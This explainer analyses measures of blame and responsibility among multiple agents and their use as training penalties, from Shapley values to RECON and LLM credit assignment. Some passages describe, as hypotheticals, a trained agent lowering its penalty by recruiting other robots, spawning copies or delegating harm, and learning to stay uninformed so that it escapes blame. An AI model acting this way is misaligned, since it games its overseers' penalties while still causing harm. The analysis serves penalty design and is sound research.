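These calculations assume we know how every agent behaves, but an investigator may have to estimate this from a limited record. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a property called Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this property, an agent never gets more blame just because the investigator is unsure about the agents' policies.

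When calculated from estimated policies, the Shapley value typically gave agents too much blame, and the excess grew as the estimates got worse. When each agent was instead given the lowest blame consistent with any plausible set of policies, no agent received too much, but the total blame assigned shrank as uncertainty increased. With this adjustment, average participation stayed closest to its values under full knowledge. The difference measure and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame at all, even when the possible errors were fairly small.

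But giving the agents the benefit of the doubt can mean blaming them too little. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that this can encourage bad behaviour, because agents then get smaller penalties for it.

### What the properties leave out

All of these properties concern results, not whether an agent broke a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of two drivers who crash at a junction. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by driving differently. The other obeyed the law but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A measure based only on what each driver could have changed would assign more blame to the driver who obeyed the law. A court would presumably also consider that the first driver ran a stop sign.

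The properties also don't determine which change to an agent we should consider. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several changes in teams of language-model agents, including removing an agent and replacing its model. It measures how evenly the credit is spread, on a scale where 1 means equal shares. In a planning task where one agent coordinated the others, the score was 0.58 for removing agents and 0.93 for replacing their models. Removing the coordinator can stop the whole team from working, while replacing its model leaves an agent in that role. Both divisions used the Shapley value, so its properties don't determine which one to use.

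Lu and colleagues also treat the weights on coalitions as a design choice. In their tests, the difference measure identified the most important agents about as well as methods that average over many coalitions. Its lack of efficiency matters less when a developer only wants to know which agent to improve, because the scores then don't need to add up.

### The properties side by side

The 2021 paper doesn't cover the degree of responsibility, but we can work out that measure's properties from earlier cases. It assigns the three robots a total of 24 units for 12 units of harm, so it lacks validity and efficiency. It also lacks rationality. When two robots block a corridor together and neither would block it alone, each gets 12 units, for a total of 24, although the pair could have prevented only 12.

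In simple yes-or-no cases, where the causal model has no variables besides the agents' acts and the harm, the agents' degrees of responsibility can add up to more than the harm, but not to less if the agents could have prevented it. If the smallest group that could have prevented the harm has k members, each member becomes decisive once the other k − 1 change their acts. Each therefore has a degree of at least 1/k, and their degrees add up to at least 1, which is the whole harm.

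Degree of responsibility satisfies symmetry, invariance and contribution monotonicity in simple cases, but can lose all three when the model contains more detail or some agents didn't act. Suzy and Billy have the same marginal contributions, but they get 6 and 0 once the model includes whose rock hit, which violates both symmetry and contribution monotonicity. The bodyguard who put an antidote in unpoisoned coffee has a degree of 1/2 for the victim's survival. If the assassin's default is also not to poison the coffee, the antidote adds nothing to any coalition, so the degree of 1/2 violates invariance.

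The degree of responsibility doesn't satisfy performance monotonicity even in simple cases. With A and C parked, B gets 6 units for parking and 0 for driving on, although the harm is 12 either way. Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed the repaired formula in 2022 with a similar aim, but with equal weights it still gives B 3 units for parking and 0 for driving on, so it doesn't satisfy the full property either.

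In the table, "simple cases" means that the property holds in yes-or-no cases where every agent acted and extra participation never prevents the harm.

| Property | Degree of responsibility × harm | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Difference penalty | Average participation | Max-efficient rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency | No | Yes | No, only 2-efficiency | No | No, only average efficiency | No |
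| Rationality | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Symmetry | Simple cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on tie-breaking |
| Invariance | Simple cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | Simple cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Performance monotonicity | No | No | No | Yes | Only with the same pivotal agents | No |

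## What an agent learns when a measure becomes its penalty

Performance monotonicity concerns one agent that changes its policy while the others keep theirs. In training, the others are often learning too, which changes each agent's penalty. The property is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a penalty to lead a group of agents to a good outcome.

We can check by following the agents' best responses. An agent's best response is the act that leaves it with the most reward after its penalty, given what the others are doing now. Real learning is slower and noisier, but it tends to move agents in the same direction.

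### Five robots in a corridor

The numbers in the following example, which isn't from a published study, follow from the definitions of the four measures, as do those in the other robot examples below.

Suppose five identical robots each gain 3.5 units, say of saved time, by parking in a corridor. Any three of them block it and cause 12 units of harm, and a fourth or fifth adds no further harm. All five start out parked, and they can change their choices one at a time. A robot that drives on gains nothing and receives no penalty, so a parked robot leaves only if its penalty is more than 3.5.

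| Robots parked | Degree of responsibility × harm | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Difference penalty | Total gains minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 12 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The difference penalty is 0 for each of the five robots, because the other four would block the corridor anyway. The Shapley value gives each robot a penalty of 2.4. Both penalties are below 3.5, so no robot leaves.

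Under the degree of responsibility, each robot receives a penalty of 4, because two others would have to leave before it became decisive. One robot therefore leaves. The remaining four each receive a penalty of 6, so another leaves. The last three each receive a penalty of 12, so one more leaves and the corridor opens. The remaining two receive no penalty, and none of the others comes back, because a robot that returned would bring the number back to three and receive a penalty of 12.

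The Banzhaf value starts out the same way. The penalty is 4.5 for each of the five robots and stays at 4.5 each after the first one leaves, so a second leaves too. But the penalty for the last three is only 3 each, which is less than they gain, so they stay and the corridor remains blocked.

The last column gives total welfare, the robots' gains minus the harm. It leaves out the penalties because they are only numbers in a training signal. Welfare is 5.5 under both the difference penalty and the Shapley value, 7 under the degree of responsibility and −1.5 under the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf penalty is worse than no penalty because two robots give up their parking spaces without reducing the harm.

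Under some of the measures, the outcome depends on how many robots are parked at first. If only two had been parked, a third would have been penalized 12 under the difference penalty or 4 under the Shapley value, so it would have stayed away. Each of these penalties therefore has two stable outcomes, and the agents may end up in either. Under the Banzhaf value, a third robot would be penalized 3 and would park, so the only stable outcome is three parked robots, which is also the worst possible outcome.

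Trying acts at random is unlikely to get learning agents out of the outcome with five parked. Under the difference penalty, a robot is penalized for parking only when exactly two of the other four are away. If each robot stays away 10% of the time, this happens in about 5% of rounds, and the average penalty for parking is about 0.6. The average would exceed 3.5 only if the robots stayed away about a third of the time.

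### Why a penalty of 4 works here

Three robots have to leave to open the corridor. Together they give up 10.5 units and prevent 12 units of harm, so leaving is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if each robot gained more than 12/3 = 4 units by staying, which is also each robot's penalty under the degree of responsibility.

This holds more generally in simple yes-or-no cases with identical agents. If the smallest group that could end a harm H has k members, each member's penalty is H/k. Stopping together would improve total welfare if each of the k agents gains less than H/k, which is also when the penalty gives each of them a reason to stop. The penalty also doesn't deter the robots when total welfare is higher if they stay. If each gained 5, welfare would be 13 with all five parked and 10 with two, and a penalty of 4 wouldn't make any of them leave.

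The first robot to leave achieves nothing by itself, but it reduces the number that still have to go. The penalty on the rest then rises from 4 to 6 and then to 12, so the robots keep withdrawing. The Banzhaf value falls at the last step because it averages over coalitions that could have formed. When three robots are all needed, each is decisive for only one of the four possible coalitions of the other two.

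The argument depends on equal gains. Suppose the five robots gain 1, 3.5, 10, 10 and 10 units. The first leaves when the penalty is 4, the second when it is 6, and one of the others when it is 12. Together they give up 14.5 units to prevent a harm of 12. This happens because the penalty divides the harm equally among the robots that have to leave, regardless of how much each gives up by leaving.

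### When everyone stops at once

The degree of responsibility also did well because the robots responded one at a time. If all five had responded to the penalty of 4 at the same time, they would all have left, and welfare would have fallen from 5.5 to 0.

The same thing can happen with A, B and C. Suppose each gains 5 by parking. Their penalties under the degree of responsibility are 12, 6 and 6, so if they all respond at once, all three leave. Together they lose 15 to avoid a harm of 12, although A could have cleared the corridor alone by giving up 5. Under each of the other three measures, only A's penalty exceeds 5, so only A leaves, and welfare is 10, the best possible result.

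Once the corridor is empty, each robot finds that under the degree of responsibility it could park there alone without blocking anything, so all three return. If they keep responding simultaneously, the corridor alternates between blocked and empty.

A designer can prevent this by letting the robots learn in turn, or by changing only a few of them at a time, but the order still affects welfare. If A responds first, B and C keep their places and welfare is 10. If B and then C respond first, A is left alone with a gain of 5, and neither of the others can return without causing a blockage. The penalty ends the harm in both cases, but it doesn't ensure that the robot whose departure reduces welfare least is the one that leaves.

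If the robots are copies of one trained policy, they can't take turns learning, because an update changes all of them at once. It would then make more sense to treat the copies as a single agent and penalize it for the whole harm.

### One trained agent among people

So far, everyone in the corridor has responded to the penalty. But often only one of those involved is an AI system in training, and the rest are people or machines that someone else controls.

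Suppose a robot gains 5 units by parking where a person is going to leave a cart in any case. Either the robot or the cart is enough to block the corridor and cause 12 units of harm. The robot's penalty is 6 under the degree of responsibility, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. This is more than its gain, so it drives on. The cart still blocks the corridor, so the robot has given up its task without preventing any harm. Under the difference penalty, the robot's penalty is 0 because the harm happens whether or not it parks. It therefore parks, and welfare is 5 units higher.

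The difference penalty also gives the right incentive when the robot isn't sure what the person will do. If the person leaves the cart there with probability p, parking adds an average of 12(1 − p) units of harm, so it is worthwhile if p is more than about 58%. The robot's average difference penalty is also 12(1 − p), so it parks exactly when it should. With the Shapley penalty, the robot never parks, because its average penalty is 12 − 6p, which is never less than 6.

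The advantage reverses if the cart belongs to a second robot that is also in training and also gains 5. With both parked, welfare is 10 − 12 = −2. The difference penalty is zero for each robot, so both stay. Under the other three measures, each robot's penalty is 6, so one leaves. The other then faces a penalty of 12 and leaves too. The same penalty of 6 that made the lone robot give up its task without clearing the corridor now leads both robots to clear it. A designer therefore needs to know who else will respond to a penalty before choosing it.

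One objection to the difference penalty is that it gives an AI system no reason to refuse to help with a fraud if another system would help instead. A designer may still want it to refuse, because "someone else would have done it anyway" is a poor excuse. But a penalty based on the degree of responsibility is a weak substitute for a rule against fraud, because it shrinks as more helpers become involved, while the rule applies however many there are. Triantafyllou and colleagues see judging agents by results and judging them by rules as complementary. They note that rules have their own problems, since avoiding a crash may matter more than keeping to a speed limit.

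### Drawing in a second cause

An agent may also be able to influence who else acts, and this can change its penalty. The table shows what each agent pays when any one of those acting would have been enough to cause the 12 units of harm:

| Agents acting | Degree of responsibility × harm | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Difference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
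| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

A robot that gains 8 units by parking won't park alone, because its penalty would be 12. But if it can get an idle robot to park beside it, its penalty falls to 6 or zero, and parking becomes worthwhile. The idle robot gains nothing, so together the two robots gain 8 units and cause 12 units of harm.

The incentive is strongest under the difference penalty. Once a second robot is in place, the first receives no penalty, so it would cause the harm for even the smallest gain. Performance monotonicity doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the other agents' policies are fixed, and here the agent is changing them.

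A robot could learn this by trial and error, without any plan to avoid blame. It might just find that the penalty for parking is smaller after it has signalled to a neighbour. A more capable agent could start a copy of itself or give the same harmful task to two assistants. An agent can also act as its own second cause, like the assassin who had another chance to poison the water, unless the formula rules this out.

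### Holding the others at a baseline

One remedy is to calculate the penalty as if the other agents were following some fixed baseline behaviour b, whatever they actually did:

penalty(a) = H(a, b) − H(default, b)

If the idle robot stays idle in the baseline, the robot that recruited it receives a penalty of 12 whether it parks alone or with others, so recruiting no longer reduces it.

But the baseline must include anyone who would have acted anyway. If it leaves out the person's cart, the trained robot is again penalized 12 for harm that it couldn't have prevented. Wolpert and colleagues' effect set separates causes that the agent brought in from those that would have been there regardless, because it resets everything that the agent's act affects and nothing else. In the comparison, the recruited robot goes back to being idle but the cart stays where it is, so the penalty is 12 in the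 case with the recruited robot and 0 in the case with the cart.

To use this method, the designer has to know what the agent influences. That may be easy if the agent sent a message that the system logged, but harder if the other robots were reacting to how it moved.

A fixed baseline also makes it harder for identical agents to take different roles. With five robots that each gain 3.5 from parking, the best outcome is for two to park and three to leave. If the baseline for each robot is that two others park, each gets a penalty of 12 for parking, whatever the others do. All five leave, and welfare is 0. If the baseline is that all the others park, the penalty is 0 and all five park. No common baseline gives three of them a reason to leave and the other two a reason to park. The designer could give two robots priority and calculate the penalties of the other three as if those two were parked.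 Each of the three would then face a penalty of 12 for parking, so they would leave.

Fixing only the behaviour of agents outside a coalition, as Mu and Najib do, doesn't solve the problem of the second cause. Two robots that could each block the corridor alone would still get 6 units each, because the Shapley value also counts the coalition in which the recruited robot acts as it actually did. Mu and Najib calculate equilibria for agents that weigh their shares against other rewards, but they leave the use of these shares in reinforcement learning to future work.

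### Penalties that reward not finding out

Degree of blame and blameworthiness both depend on an agent's beliefs, so using them as penalties in training avoids punishing the agent for bad luck. But an agent that doesn't know about a harm also gets a smaller penalty for causing it, and training can change an agent's beliefs as well as its acts.

Suppose a robot gains 3.5 units by parking in a corridor that people need half the time. Parking there does them 12 units of harm if they need the corridor and none otherwise. The robot can check first without losing anything, but if it doesn't, it wrongly believes there is only a 5% chance that anyone needs the corridor. Its penalty is 12 times its believed chance of causing harm.

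| What the robot does | Average gain | Average penalty | Average reward after penalty | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks without checking | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 6 |
| Checks, and parks only if nobody needs the corridor | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |

Training therefore favours the robot that doesn't check, although it causes 6 units of harm for a gain of 3.5. This can happen even if the robot never decides to stay ignorant. By its own estimate, checking would be worth 0.95 × 3.5, or about 3.3 units, which is more than 2.9. But when it checks, it finds people in the corridor half the time and earns only 1.75 on average, so it learns by trial and error to stop checking.

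The robot benefits from ignorance only because ignorance makes it underestimate the harm. If it were still uncertain but correctly believed that the chance of harm was 50%, its expected penalty for parking without checking would be 6 units, so it would check.

Blameworthiness can also give an agent too little reason to gather information, even when its beliefs are accurate. Suppose a robot has to park in one of two corridors, and people need one of them today. The robot doesn't know which, so it expects a 50% chance of causing harm in either. Because switching corridors wouldn't reduce this chance, its blameworthiness is 0. It has no reason to read a schedule that shows which corridor is free, even though this would prevent an average of 6 units of harm.

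To fix this, the designer has to include ways of getting information among the alternatives, such as "read the schedule, then choose", as well as different places to park. Compared with reading the schedule first, the robot's choice raised the chance of harm from 0 to 50%, so its blameworthiness is 0.5 if reading the schedule has no drawbacks.

For the robot with the mistaken belief, the designer could base the penalty on the beliefs a reasonable agent would have had, one of Chockler and Halpern's options. The designer could also base it on their own estimate of the risk, or on the harm that occurs. The robot would then be penalized an average of 6 units for parking without checking. Penalizing actual harm does punish an agent for bad luck, but luck tends to average out over thousands of training runs, unlike in a verdict about a single accident.

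If a training penalty gave agents the benefit of the doubt when an investigator lacked information, as Triantafyllou and colleagues' adjustment for uncertainty does, it could reward an agent for being unpredictable or keeping poor records.

### Teams that share exactly what they produce

Economists have long studied a related problem with dividing a whole result among the people who produced it. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considers how to pay team members when nobody can observe their individual efforts. If their pay always adds up to what the team produces, members have a reason to do too little, because each must supply all of their own extra effort but shares the benefit with the others. Rasmusen (1987) describes the same incentive in terms of shirking, where a member keeps the whole benefit of doing less work while everyone shares the loss.

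The mathematics shows how general this is. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof in a set of notes on Holmstrom's paper. Let x be the team's output, aᵢ the effort of member i, vᵢ(aᵢ) the cost of that effort to the member, and sᵢ(x) the member's pay. The efficient level of effort is the one at which a little more would cost as much as it adds to output:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

But a member who cares about their own pay and effort stops where a little more effort costs as much as it adds to their pay:

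sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, which means each member's pay rises by the full amount of any increase in output. But if the members' pay adds up to the output, the increases in their pay must add up to the increase in output, so they can't each equal the whole increase unless the team has only one member.

This argument works only for pay that changes smoothly with output, but Border's full proof also covers pay that jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. Suppose output falls a small amount ε below the efficient level. Any of the n members could have caused this by working less, saving about ε in effort. Nobody knows who did it, so to deter everyone, each member's pay has to fall by at least about ε, which is at least about nε in total. But total pay has to equal output, so it falls only by ε.

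The same thing happens when agents divide a harm. Suppose two robots are about to cause 12 units of harm, and each can reduce it by taking care. Taking a units of care reduces the harm by a and takes a²/2 units of effort, counted on the same scale as harm. The total of harm and effort is lowest when each robot takes 1 unit of care, which leaves 10 units of harm and takes 1 unit of effort, for a total of 11. If they split the penalty for the harm equally, each unit of care lowers a robot's own penalty by only half a unit, so each takes half a unit of care and the total rises to 11.25. Each robot would take the right amount of care if it were penalized for all the harm, but the penalties would then add up to 20 units for 10 units of harm.

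Rasmusen shows that shares that add up to the total can still work if the team's members are risk averse enough or wealthy enough. This exception doesn't help much with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains agents to maximise their average reward and so doesn't make them risk averse.

A more useful remedy is to let the shares add up to less than the team produces. In Border's example, each member gets a bonus that more than makes up for their effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. If the others do their part, a member who shirks loses their own bonus, so nobody has a reason to shirk. But if the others all shirk, one member may be unable to reach the target alone, and then has no reason to try. This is like the five robots under the difference penalty, where no single departure would open the corridor.

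Holmstrom argues that a team needs someone to run incentive schemes that don't balance the budget, and that this gives firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships that distribute everything among their members. Someone who designs a training penalty is already outside the team and has no budget to balance.

Holmstrom's result doesn't prove that Shapley penalties must fail. Border's version of it assumes that only the team's total output is observable and that output always rises smoothly with effort. Neither holds in the corridor, where the measures use a record of which robots parked and the blockage happens all at once. *How to share it out* (2017) describes a rule that divides a team's entire output unevenly and still leads to efficient effort, which is possible because the shares depend on some statistic of the members' efforts.

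An uneven rule also works for the five robots that each gain 3.5. We put them in a fixed order and penalize the third parked robot in that order for all 12 units of harm. When that robot leaves, the fourth becomes the third one parked and leaves too, followed by the fifth. The first two are never penalized, and welfare reaches 7. The penalties always add up to the harm, and the result is the same if the robots all respond at once, because only one has a reason to leave at any time.

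The rule is not symmetric, since identical robots receive different penalties. It can also make too many robots leave. If each robot gained 5, the last three would still leave, although it would be better for all five to stay. An asymmetric rule can still violate performance monotonicity. In the earlier doorway example, suppose we penalize two robots for the harm each adds in a fixed order. The first robot's penalty is 0 if both park but 6.6 if it moves to the doorway, although its move reduces the harm.

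### Shapley shares and stable outcomes

Shapley shares have another advantage when the agents are learning. If the agents respond one at a time, they will eventually settle. Gopalakrishnan (2013) lists the Shapley value and its weighted variants among the rules known to guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium, where no agent has to randomise. The marginal contribution, which corresponds to the difference penalty, also guarantees one.

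The reason is that every move that benefits the agent making it also raises a single score for the whole group. With m identical robots parked, this score is their total gain minus the Shapley penalties they would have paid on arrival if they had come one by one:

score = 3.5m − (12/3 + 12/4 + … + 12/m)

The bracket is 0 when fewer than three are parked.

| Robots parked | Score under the Shapley value | Actual welfare |
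|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 5.5 |

When the fifth robot parks, the score rises by 1.1, which is that robot's gain of 3.5 minus its penalty of 2.4. Each move raises the score, so the robots can't return to an earlier outcome, and because the number of possible outcomes is finite, they must eventually stop. They stop where no single move would raise the score, with either two or five parked. The score is higher with five, but actual welfare is higher with two, so the robots are guaranteed to settle, but not necessarily on the best outcome.

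Under the difference penalty, the score is actual welfare, so it is highest at the best outcome. But to get from five parked robots to two, the group would have to pass through four and three, where welfare is lower than at five.

Jason Marden and Adam Wierman have studied how to give agents individual goals in this kind of system, including cases in which each extra participant adds less to the overall benefit than the one before. In *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, Marden and Roughgarden note that agents whose goals are their Shapley values often have equilibria close to the best result. Results for systems with diminishing returns don't carry over to the corridor, which lacks them because the third robot causes all the harm and the fourth and fifth cause none.

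The degree of responsibility has no such score in the case of A, B and C. If C is already parked and A arrives before B, A faces a penalty of 12 and B a penalty of 6, for a total of 18. If B arrives before A, B faces 0 and A faces 12, for a total of 12. The same three robots end up in the corridor either way, so the two totals would have to be equal if such a score existed. The robots in these examples do settle if they respond one at a time, but the argument that guarantees this for Shapley shares doesn't apply to the degree of responsibility.

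## Computing cost and results in trained systems

With three robots, the table of coalition worths has eight rows, and anyone can fill it in by hand. Each extra robot doubles the number of rows. The difference penalty grows much more slowly, because it compares what happened with one alternative per robot. The table shows how many times someone would have to work out the harm to score every agent:

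| Agents | Difference penalty | Shapley value, estimated from 1,000 random orders | Exact Shapley or Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3,000 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 10,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 20,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 101 | 100,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The estimates in the third column average what each agent adds over random orders, or over random coalitions for the Banzhaf value. For B in the corridor, an estimate from 100 random orders is typically off by about 0.45 from the true value of 2. Estimates from random orders still add up to the harm, because the contributions in each order do, but identical agents may get different shares. With the 100 fishermen, each order assigns the whole loss to a single fisherman, so after 100 random orders about 37 of them would have an estimated share of zero. Symmetry gives the exact answer of 1/100 each without sampling.

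Researchers already use Shapley values to analyse failures in groups of robots. *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Path Finding Execution Failures* divides the blame for a fleet's poor performance among faulty events, such as a robot's departure from its planned path, instead of among the robots. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) scales the agents' Shapley values so they add up to 1 and calls the result the "degree of responsibility", which differs from Chockler and Halpern's measure of the same name.

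### Searching for causes

Finding a degree of responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense requires a search for the smallest set of changes that makes an act decisive. Chockler and Halpern measure the difficulty of this search by the number of questions we would need to put to an oracle, an imagined device that instantly answers any question of a certain type. If every variable is yes-or-no, the type is NP, which covers questions about whether some combination passes a test that is quick to run. An example is "Is there a set of at most three changes after which the harm depends on B?" Each answer halves the range of possible degrees, so a model with n variables needs about log₂ n questions, or about ten for 1,000 variables.

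The oracle's questions are harder when variables can take more than two values. Part (b) of the definition of a cause requires the harm to still occur whichever other variables we restore to their actual values. The oracle then has to find a set of changes that works for every possible restoration, which puts the question on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP.

Real computers have no oracle, and no known method answers every NP question in polynomial time, so even ten questions may each be very hard to answer. Computing the degree of blame multiplies the work because it requires a separate search for every situation the agent considered possible, although the searches can run in parallel.

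*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a faster way to search for causes when agents act many times. The program builds a tree of hypothetical changes. It picks a time step, an agent and a different action for that agent, then either tests the result or adds another change at a later step. Once a set of changes prevents the outcome, the program skips larger sets that contain those changes, because a cause has to be minimal. It spends more time on branches that have produced high degrees of responsibility or brought the outcome closer to changing.

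The program was tested on three card games, Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, using 50 lost games for each hand size. With ten cards per player, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. An exhaustive search of a single game can take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades.

This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, though, because an exhaustive search usually finds the right answer long before it finishes. In one configuration, a brute-force search of the same tree needed about five times as many steps as the guided search to reach the right answer, and in four others the guided search needed at least 30% fewer steps. The researchers knew when each method had succeeded because they had already calculated the answers. Without them, an investigator who stops early can't be sure that the program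 has found the cause that gives an agent its highest degree of responsibility.

### When chance played a part

A faster search doesn't help if we don't know what would have happened otherwise. Suppose A's brakes are so bad that the corridor is blocked half the time, whether A tries to park there or to drive on. This fits a causal model in which a hidden coin toss causes a blockage on heads and none on tails, whatever A does. It also fits a model in which heads causes a blockage only if A tries to park, and tails causes one only if A tries to drive on.

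Both models give a 50% chance of a blockage whether A tries to park or drives on, so no number of test runs could distinguish them. But they give A different degrees of responsibility if it tried to park and the corridor was blocked. The degree is 0 under the first model, where driving on would have changed nothing, and 1 under the second, where driving on would have kept the corridor clear.

Penalties based on average harm avoid this problem. A's average difference penalty is 6 − 6 = 0 under both models, because the penalty depends only on how likely a blockage is after each act. Chance is therefore a bigger problem for judging what happened on one afternoon than for setting a training penalty.

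Triantafyllou and Radanovic deal with chance by assuming a particular family of causal models, which determines the counterfactuals. When they don't know the chance events behind a game, they draw ten sets of events that fit the record, calculate the degrees of responsibility for each set and average them. In more than 75% of runs, the largest error in either agent's degree was at most 0.25, which is half the difference between the degree of a decisive agent and that of an agent one change away from being decisive. More computing power would not have removed these errors, because the record didn't contain enough information about the chance events.

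*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the effect of changing an action between the agents and the environment through which it works. In its medical example, a clinician gets 73.5% of the blame for an action instead of all of it.

### A side-effect penalty divided among robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian used blame to change what robots do. In their method, RECON, each robot first plans the best way to do its own task, without knowing about side effects. After a central monitor divides the joint penalty among the robots, each robot plans again, still putting its task first but avoiding its share of the penalty where it can.

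For each robot i, RECON calculates

bᵢ = ½ · [R\* + ε + (R − Rᵢ)]

and then charges it

Bᵢ = R · bᵢ / (sum of b over all robots)

R is the actual joint penalty, and R\* is the highest joint penalty possible in any state. Rᵢ is the lowest joint penalty that robot i could have achieved while the others stayed as they were. To find it, RECON varies only features that matter for the side effect, such as the size of the shelf the robot carries, and keeps the robot's location fixed. ε, which is 0.0001 in the experiments, prevents division by zero.

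Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe the blame as proportional to a robot's ability to reduce the harm, but the R\* term makes the shares much more equal. Suppose the actual and maximum penalties are both 10, and one of two robots could have prevented all of the penalty and the other none of it. Their values of b are 10 and 5, so the second robot still receives a third of the blame (5/15). No robot receives more than about twice as much blame as another in the same state.

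The formula gives A a share of 6, and B and C shares of 3 each. If we add a fourth robot, D, parked in another building, the shares become 4.8 for A and 2.4 for each of the others. D gets the same share as B and C even though it had nothing to do with the blockage, so RECON lacks the null-player property. If only one robot in 100 could have prevented the harm, and the penalty was at its maximum, that robot's share would be about 2% of the penalty.

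These shares do less damage here than they would in ordinary reinforcement learning. The robots' tasks take priority, so the penalty is used only to choose between plans that are equally good for the task, or within a permitted margin of the best. A robot won't abandon its task to avoid an unfair penalty. The penalty affects its choice only if its share would be lower in other states it could reach.

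#### Coral, kitchens and corridors

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings, with five maps of each:

- Underwater robots collect chemical samples, and residue damages coral if several of them carry samples close to it.
- Kitchen robots cook soup and clean up, but have to keep food away from smelly rubbish bins.
- Warehouse robots carry shelves through narrow corridors that human workers also need.

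In the experiments, the half of the robots with the most blame received new plans. RECON reduced the side-effect penalty more than the two alternatives, one based on difference rewards and one in which each robot also accounts for the effects on others. With 100 robots, RECON took about 4 minutes for the underwater setting, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen, which was 18–38% longer than difference rewards took.

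They also ran the underwater task on two real wheeled robots indoors, on a map where the robots couldn't avoid every side effect:

| Method | States with side effects |
|---|---|
| RECON, with learned penalties for new situations | 10.3% |
| Difference rewards | 38.9% |
| No treatment | 40.3% |
| Each robot also considers others | 46.8% |

This is a large improvement, but RECON's way of dividing blame may not have caused it. On the real robots, RECON also used supervised learning to extend the penalties to situations the original plans hadn't reached, and the description of the difference-reward method includes no such step. The simulations are better evidence for the formula, because RECON did better there even without this extra learning.

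The difference-reward method may not have been a fair comparison either. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the largest penalty the robot could have caused, instead of the penalty under a harmless default, so a robot doing the worst it could would get a score of 0. The printed formula may just contain a misprint.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian didn't test the Shapley value. They ruled it out as too expensive for hundreds of agents, and because existing methods don't restrict the counterfactuals to features that matter for side effects. But two robots have only four coalitions. Even with 100 robots, the simulated penalty would have made the exact Shapley value easy to calculate. For each harmful feature, such as carrying a large shelf, the penalty is

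β · log(αN + 1)

where N is the number of robots with that feature, and α and β are constants. If the default is a harmless feature, these N robots are interchangeable and the others add nothing, so each of the N robots simply gets an equal share. With ten robots, natural logarithms and both constants set to 1, the total penalty is 2.40 and each robot's Shapley value is 0.24. Its difference penalty would be log 11 − log 10, or about 0.10. An experiment comparing RECON with the Shapley value was therefore within reach.

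#### Other penalties for joint harm

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination*, by Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, addresses the same kind of side effect as RECON, but has the agents coordinate instead of giving each one a separate penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider this impractical for large groups.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) also turns responsibility scores into penalties for individual agents. It derives the smallest penalty that keeps harmful behaviour below a chosen level, and reports that the penalties improved the trade-off between harm and overall welfare in its experiments. The paper compares its penalties to potential-based reward shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy. This comparison is misleading because a penalty that discourages a harmful equilibrium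 has to change which behaviour is best.

### Credit for success, blame for the first error

Developers of language-model agents face a similar problem in training, where a team of agents may exchange dozens of messages and get a single score at the end. The developers then need to determine which messages were responsible for that score. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes one method for successful runs and another for failures.

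The running example is a team with a planner, an agent that queries a database and an analyst. If the team succeeds, the planner's share is its Shapley value. The method estimates how the team would do without the planner by replaying the recorded conversation up to the planner's first message. The other agents then write new messages, while the planner produces only a baseline output, which can be empty.

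A second step divides each agent's share φ among its k messages. A judge, which may be another language model, labels each message +1, 0 or −1, according to whether it fits the agent's overall contribution. The message's reward is

φ · [1/k + λ · (label − the agent's average label)]

where λ is at most 1/2. Suppose the planner's share is 0.6 and its three messages have the labels +1, 0 and −1. With λ at 1/2, their rewards are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.6.

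If the team fails, its score is 0, so the Shapley values would add up to 0 and give little guidance. The method instead identifies the first message that led toward the failure. It then trains the agent to prefer a better message at that point, and evaluates later messages separately so that it doesn't penalize attempts to repair the mistake.

Scoring a failure as 0 causes difficulty because it leaves the Shapley value nothing to divide. If the failure causes a measurable harm, such as 12 units of delay, the Shapley value can divide those units as well as it divides a success. The search for the first error saves time by repeatedly halving the conversation, but this works reliably only if a conversation that goes wrong stays wrong. If agents can repair mistakes, as Yang and colleagues want, the error identified as the first may depend on which side of a repair the search lands. The proposal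 is purely theoretical, so the paper does not show how much either problem matters in training.

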